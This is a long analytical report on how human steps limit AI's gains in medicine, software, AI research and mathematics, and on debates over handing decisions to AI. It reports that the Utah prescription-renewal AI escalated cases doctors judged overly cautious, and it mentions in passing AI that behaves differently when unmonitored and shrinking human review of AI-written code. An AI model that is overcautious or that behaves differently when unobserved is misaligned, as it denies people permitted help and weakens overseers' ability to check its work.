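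In the colonoscopy study *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without, a relative increase of 8%. The extra growths were mostly very small, and detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not rise significantly. An 8% increase in cases would raise the average time per case from 1 day to 3.6 in a service that receives 9 cases a day. Pathologists may also get more work. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which rarely turn into cancer.

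By the same arithmetic, a small increase in capacity can shorten delays substantially. At 9.5 referrals a day, raising the scanner's capacity from 10 to 10.5 cuts the average time from 2 days to 1. Scanning urgent patients first also helps them if the software identifies them correctly. With one patient in ten marked urgent, those patients would finish in about 0.2 days and everyone else in 2.2, while the overall average would stay at 2. LungIMPACT, the British trial of chest X-ray software, changed the order in which staff reported X-rays but not the order of the CT queue.

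### Ambulances, beds and home care

AI can move patients through a hospital faster when the next team is ready to receive them. Some stroke patients need a thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes the clot through a blood vessel, but only certain hospitals offer it. In England, software from the company Brainomix helps doctors at other hospitals read brain scans and decide whom to transfer. An observational study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Nagaratnam and colleagues (2025) covered more than 450,000 stroke patients. In the 26 hospitals that introduced the software as part of the evaluation, the share of patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6%. At other hospitals it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. Patients whose scans went through the software left for the specialist hospital about an hour sooner.

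The software can account for only part of the increase, because rates rose everywhere. The hospitals that adopted it may also have been improving faster for other reasons. The result depended on the availability of ambulances and specialist teams, and 4.6% is still less than half of the health service's 10% target.

For many other patients, the delay comes at the end of the stay. Lord Darzi's *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England* (2024) found that 13% of beds held people waiting for social care or a place somewhere more suitable. Suppose a patient spends one day waiting for a diagnosis, four days in treatment and three days waiting for a carer at home. If AI halves the wait for a diagnosis, the patient is ready to leave half a day sooner. But if the home-care service has a waiting list and can take only a fixed number of new clients a day, the patient waits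 half a day longer at the end. The patient benefits from earlier treatment, but the hospital frees no bed for the people queuing in the emergency department.

### Do doctors lose skill?

The people hospitals rely on to catch the software's mistakes may also become worse at it. The main clinical evidence is a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors by Budzyń and colleagues, in which the doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by six percentage points after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this fall. After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors could not reserve it for particular patients. However, the number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the three months before to 1,382 in the three months after. Doctors could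 also have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried.

Critics also disagreed about what a real decline would mean. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may spend more effort on bringing the whole bowel wall into view. This is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on, as if they were waiting for its marks.

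Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if AI weakens doctors' unaided skill, randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have lost some of that skill.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss, but its results overlap with those of the Polish study. Among experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI software was removed were 0.93 times those before it was introduced, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with a margin from 0.53 to 0.89. A decline of 11% to 24% in the odds would fit both. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones. The share of procedures in which less experienced doctors found a polyp of that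 size rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but nearly all of the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can make a routine medical decision, renewing prescriptions, without a doctor. The company Doctronic began doing this there in January 2026. State and federal law do not technically allow it, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

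*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database for a newer dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal of up to 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

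Under the agreement, doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, review every renewal for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which doctors review a 10% sample. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor still had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy.

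In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice if it had failed to ask something. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

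These figures suggest that in the final phase, doctors would handle the 28 escalations in every 100 requests and check four to seven of the renewals, so their caseload would fall by about two thirds. If Doctronic eliminated the overly cautious escalations, doctors would handle 23 to 27 cases. Doctronic has a reason to make that change because it pays for doctors' time, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more. The state says it is in no hurry for this, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

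The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. But even if 250 patients had no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, and a doctor checked every prescription renewal for those patients. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in April for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The state kept the pilot running and formed a joint working group with the board. Later changes include stricter requirements on health records and continuity of care. By October there were four pilots, and two large health systems,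 Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The new pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### Who pays and who is liable

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, points out a drawback of removing the doctor from renewals. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems, so a seemingly administrative renewal can be the only reason a patient has their blood pressure measured. Utah's agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

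Payment can favor automation. Doctors who renew prescriptions by email do unpaid work, as Mello notes, so clinics have little reason to make renewals easy. Doctronic charged $4 for each one at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But being able to charge for a product isn't enough to make its use widespread. American insurers have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021, yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for it by mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

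Liability for AI prescription renewals is less settled. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm, but nobody signs an autonomous renewal. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI takes on the same responsibility, mostly because no one has brought the question to court. Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability, while its agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue. The company has since updated the terms to clarify this, and it carries malpractice insurance for the AI.

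If that insurance is affordable and courts accept it, a company could replace the doctor's signature as well as the doctor's work, removing one of the strongest reasons to keep a person in the process. If a court holds the company to a stricter standard than a doctor, firms may prefer to keep paying someone to sign. But a doctor who signs hundreds of renewals a day without time to read them would give patients little protection, even though the signatures would satisfy the law.

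## Output measurements in software, research and mathematics

Writing software takes little physical work, so AI can complete more of the steps before it has to wait for a person. Each step also leaves a dated record, so researchers can see where a gain in output shrinks. AI laboratories develop their models by writing software, so these records are some of the most direct evidence on whether human bottlenecks slow AI's own development.

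### From code to released software

Programmers save their work in bundles of changes called commits. A pull request asks colleagues to review a change and merge it into the shared code, and a release is a version that users can install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured all three for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They dated each developer's first use of AI tools with the help of usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who now appear not to use AI do use it privately.

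The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the shrinkage may come from how output is counted. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same feature, and a release may now contain more changes than it used to, so 30% more releases could bring users more than 30% more improvement. But the app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps multiplied on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, rose less on Google Play and barely changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The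 researchers could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. If users have no more hours to spend on apps, their time is a human bottleneck that developers cannot relieve by hiring.

Demirer and colleagues use the rate at which the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one step and the human effort at the next. Suppose code and human effort matter equally and that both start at 1, as does output. With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. With 2.8 times as much code and 50% more human effort, output rises to 1.80. Once code is plentiful, extra reviewing time raises output far more than extra code does.

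The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, but it is correct only if scarce human effort caused all of the shrinkage. If weak demand or the way releases are counted explains some of it, the true elasticity is higher. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and merged pull requests per engineer, the company's target, rose 2.3-fold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from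 developers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. A comparison of developers with their colleagues in the same month attributes a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came to all developers at once in early 2026, so the effect of AI is between about 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. Heavy users gained the most and light users gained nothing. The gain was 44% in code the company had started since 2022. In older code it was 12%, which could be due to chance.

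Reviewers were the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose roughly 1.7-fold, so people did more careful reviewing than before. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Had the company insisted on human comments for 39% of its pull requests, the same reviewing effort would have supported 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times. The company exceeded that limit by requiring less human review.

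Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests, though. A reversal shows that somebody noticed a serious problem, and people notice fewer problems in code they have not read. Code that works but is hard to maintain may also cause no problems for years.

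The findings of He and colleagues fit the GitHub figures better than the headlines suggest. A doubling of pull requests is close to the 2.5-fold rise on GitHub, and they did not measure releases or customers' use of the product, the measures on which the GitHub gains mostly disappeared.

Open-source projects show similar changes in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, project members usually closed it without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors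 who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. As at the company, there is little sign of damage so far. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in code quality after open-source projects adopted AI.

### Scientists' expectations and usage logs

Discoveries are harder to count than pull requests, so much of the evidence on science comes from asking scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of the respondents, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would let people finish research tasks faster. The study came from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.

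Discovery may speed up much less than individual research tasks do. A laboratory that used to think of nine hypotheses a month and test eight might now think of twenty and test ten. It would have more than twice as many hypotheses but only a quarter more results.

People are also bad at estimating the time they save. In a randomised trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% is out of date, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed. Scientists might also forget the time they spend correcting AI, and those who enrol in a ChatGPT plan probably like it more than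 most.

Usage logs don't rely on memory. Liao and colleagues also analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists on the plan sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of an average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This suggests that scientists still have to do the work of checking, but the logs don't measure whether anyone discovered more.

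### What success rates imply about speed

AI laboratories have begun to measure how much of their own researchers' work agents can do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

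Amdahl's law can be used to estimate a rough speedup from success rates like these. Suppose a researcher gives every task to an agent, spends a share c of the task's usual time on instructions and checking, and redoes each failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability p, work that used to take 1 unit of time now takes c + (1 − p) on average. The values of c below are invented.

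| Success rate | Speedup with no checking time | Checking takes 15% of the task | Checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (code that serves models) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 6.7 | 3.3 |

At a 25% success rate, expensive checking makes delegation slower than doing the work by hand. At 100%, checking sets the limit.

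The calculation assumes that the researcher always recognises a failure, never waits for an agent, and gets nothing useful from a failed attempt. Failed attempts often contain usable work, which would make the true speedup higher. But the success rates come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and agents would presumably do worse on the rest, which would make the true speedup lower.

A project usually mixes easy and hard tasks. If half of its working time went to monitoring and half to serving code, and checking took 15%, the project would finish 1.6 times faster. Serving code would then take 71% of the remaining time, up from half. OpenAI made the same point in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), writing that as automation progresses, the least automatable tasks take more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

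### AI-led research and the pace of progress at Anthropic

An Anthropic index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, and Claude does some of the rating itself.

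Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

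If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, Amdahl's law would still limit the overall speedup to 1.35 times. METR's guess implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. These figures can both be right if Claude also helps with the other 74% of the work, where a 27% increase in speed would explain the difference. The share of work that AI leads therefore understates its contribution.

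The public evidence for METR's estimate has large gaps. There was no comparison group, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a benchmark of well-specified tasks leaves out research with vague goals. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

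### Two measures of the models themselves

METR also tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks where a program or a known solution can check the answer. It is good evidence of how much work an agent can do alone, but weak evidence of how long a person needs to check work that has no answer key.

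The other measure is pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

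AI that speeds up research would produce a change like this, but so would other things. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the new models combined two years of ordinary human research with unused computing power. That would explain the sudden start in early 2026 even if AI had not sped up the research. The seven-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that human bottlenecks have loosened.

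Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. In OpenAI's data, for example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Broader capability indices show no break in 2026 like the one in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

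### The steps people keep in AI research

According to OpenAI's September account, people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Planning at that level made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers interviewed in the autumn still complained about the agents' judgement, but people may not keep this role for long. The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The first model was released in the early autumn and the second in November. One researcher expressed "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

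People also decide who gets computing power. Agents let researchers prepare more experiments, and the number per researcher reached a record in August, but every experiment needs chips, so someone has to rank the requests. Restricting one model does not necessarily leave its chips idle. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra-class models in August, the computing power those models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. This slowed work on the strongest model, but other models took up about 85% of the difference, so total computing barely fell.

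People check the work while it is under way as well as at the end. In over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. According to The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer may answer in a minute, but a sound answer requires understanding the repair, which takes longer for bigger repairs.

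### Mathematics with an automatic checker

Mathematicians can automate the checking of proofs. Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof once in twenty attempts, and a mathematician needs a day to check each attempt. Finding one proof then takes about 20 days of the mathematician's time. If the AI writes its proofs in Lean, it can discard the failed attempts overnight without anyone reading them.

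OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 shows how errors can get through when automatic checking is incomplete. The release included formal versions of many proofs, but not all. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised fourteen others. The proof checker Lean rejects a step with a wrong sign, so the faulty argument had presumably not been checked in Lean.

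Even when proof checking is fully automated, people have to decide which questions are worth answering. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so a person has to read the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Other mathematicians then have to judge the result's importance.

None of this work has to happen between one attempt at a proof and the next, which probably helps explain why OpenAI's model could produce so many results. Confirming a theorem also requires no chip factory or clinical trial. But this advantage applies only to questions that somebody has already stated precisely, and no program can certify that a new definition will prove fruitful. Mathematicians also need time to understand a proof before they can build on its ideas, however quickly Lean checks it.

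AI research falls between mathematics and ordinary science. A program can calculate pretraining loss, so agents can test many changes to a training method without a person reviewing each one. Every trial uses computing power, though, and a change that works on a small model may fail on a large one. No comparable score exists for whether a new model will behave honestly when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, so that work still depends on people who can judge whether a reassuring test result is reliable.

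## Arguments and evidence about automating the whole chain at once

Companies in freight, driving and software have responded to slow human steps by trying to need them less. Some writers expect this to end in whole-chain automation, in which machines also take over the checks and handoffs. The argument has five steps:

1. Automating several steps together pays more than automating them one at a time.
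2. The people who remain become scarce and costly.
3. A mixture of people and machines can perform worse than either alone.
4. When the mixture fails, companies blame the person in it.
5. Firms that drop the human step move faster than rivals that keep it.

Nobody has followed an industry through all five, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Evidence for the five steps

The evidence that joint automation brings larger gains comes mainly from models of bundled adoption, with some support from real firms. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), who held AI tools and training constant across a group of startups and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production. Demirer and colleagues count it as evidence that firms benefit from new technology mainly when they reorganise around it. The experiment doesn't show that firms gain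 by removing people, since a startup can reorganise around AI and still keep a person at every check.

Jones (2025) argued in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that bottlenecks command high prices because they are scarce. American radiologists' pay fits this, and so does some research that Li and colleagues review. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that firms' demand for labour fell when AI could do more of the work on average, but could rise when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few tasks, because workers moved to the others. Autor and Thompson (2025) found that automating the less expert parts of a job raises wages and lowers employment, while automating the expert parts does the opposite. So the remaining people become costly mainly when machines take the easy work. High pay then gives firms a reason to automate the last step and people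 a reason to train for it.

The claim that mixtures perform worst is weaker. Song's traffic model, in which road capacity is lowest when about 45% of cars are automated, depends on assumptions that recorded traffic only partly supports. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, adding a person will therefore lower quality on more tasks.

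There is good evidence that people attract blame. In 2015 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, reported that the driver was the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes. The agency used the term to mean the last event in the sequence leading to a crash, and warned against reading it as the cause. Companies and officials still repeated the figure as the share of crashes due to human error. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the federal body that investigates transport accidents, criticised it as misleading.

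After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

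It is less clear that blame leads companies to remove people, but blame does hide what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) treats the variability of human behaviour as indispensable, because most safety measures work only if people adapt them to the situation. Crash statistics count the times a driver's improvisation went wrong but not the times it prevented a crash.

The argument depends most on competition, which is also the step with the least direct evidence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage to those that give AI more control. They offer reasons but no measurements. The software company that doubled its pull requests did reduce human review, but it was pursuing an internal target, and nobody has shown that it took customers from slower rivals.

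A firm can also lose out to competitors if it removes people too soon. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent a flood of unintended orders. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because nobody there could work out quickly enough what to switch off, and a rival bought it the following year.

### Who wants to remove the human step

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, makes the business case for replacing human bottlenecks in the book *No One Works Here* (2026). In an excerpt published as MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for "decisions that a machine could have made yesterday". He adds that this does not apply to every decision. That qualification matters because managers will find it hard to know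 in advance which decisions still need a person.

Similar proposals for roads are older. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, suggested that lawmakers might one day outlaw human driving as too dangerous, then clarified that Tesla supported people's right to drive. In 2016 Madrona Venture Group, an investment firm in Seattle, proposed opening the carpool lanes of the motorway between Seattle and Vancouver to automated cars, later reserving lanes for them, and eventually allowing human drivers only at quieter times. In 2025 Japan began trials that give automated trucks a priority lane at night on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, southwest of Tokyo.

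A reserved lane would prevent most cut-ins, but it takes road space from other drivers. Suppose a motorway has four lanes that can each carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, and demand is 8,000 vehicles an hour. If 10% of them are automated, a reserved lane carries 800 vehicles. The other 7,200 have to use the three remaining lanes, which can carry only 6,000, so total traffic falls by 15%. The loss disappears only when a quarter of the vehicles are automated. Motorways have spare lanes at night, so a trial like Japan's has little effect on other drivers.

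Railways offer better evidence that removing people from a whole system can work. Paris converted Line 1 of its metro to driverless trains by the end of 2012, running them alongside trains with drivers during the change. The operator installed doors along the platform edge to keep people off the track. City streets have no such barrier, so a road reserved for machines would have to exclude pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers.

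AI companies argued in November 2026 about handing decisions over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. She cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, but also that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

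Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

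The two sides may be closer than they sound. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and that every company involved sells products that automate increasingly complex work. Amodei also accepted that society may need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors. The remaining dispute is over where a task ends and governance begins. For example, an AI that drives a car is completing a task, while one that decides which roads human drivers may use is governing, even if the same company supplies both.

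Supporters of handing over more decisions point to driverless cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive much less. But Waymo had tens of millions of miles to compare with a human record, and few decisions in government or corporate strategy repeat often enough to allow that comparison. People can also still stop driverless cars, as California's regulator did on the freeways.

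Some people in the industry accept the outcome without wanting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and rejects it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argues that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago, and had known then what AI can do today, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. He admitted he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. Low unemployment so far fits his view, but it also fits Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, in which the economy grows almost identically for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything.

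### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic paper on what happens to the people left in automated systems such as chemical plants and cockpits. It describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove them, only for the designer's own errors to become a major source of trouble. The operator is also left with every task the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary set with little support for doing them.

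Operators of an automated process usually still have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The skills needed to take over fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. They will also have to take over when something is already wrong and the work is harder than usual, and without up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a process by hand would arrive in the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

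Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no good way to judge whether those decisions are right.

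These observations support opposite conclusions. An automated plant needs skilled people, and Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely get to practise. But a person who only monitors may contribute little, which is a reason to automate the last step too. Bainbridge accepts this for processes that can fail within seconds. She argues that they need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

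Later work supports some of her claims about skill, which rested on a few early studies. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. That suggests the mental part of taking over fades faster than the manual part, at least among pilots who once flew by hand. The evidence on deskilling among doctors is more mixed.

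Bainbridge's warning about the next generation is harder to test. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand, and she feared that the machines were "riding on their skills". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) extends this to AI. Firms that stop hiring juniors save money now but later lack the senior staff those juniors would have become, which the paper calls capability debt. If it takes ten years to train a senior engineer, a firm that stops hiring beginners today will not see the shortage until the 2030s. It must choose without knowing whether AI will be able to do the senior work by then.

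### When one link can damage the rest

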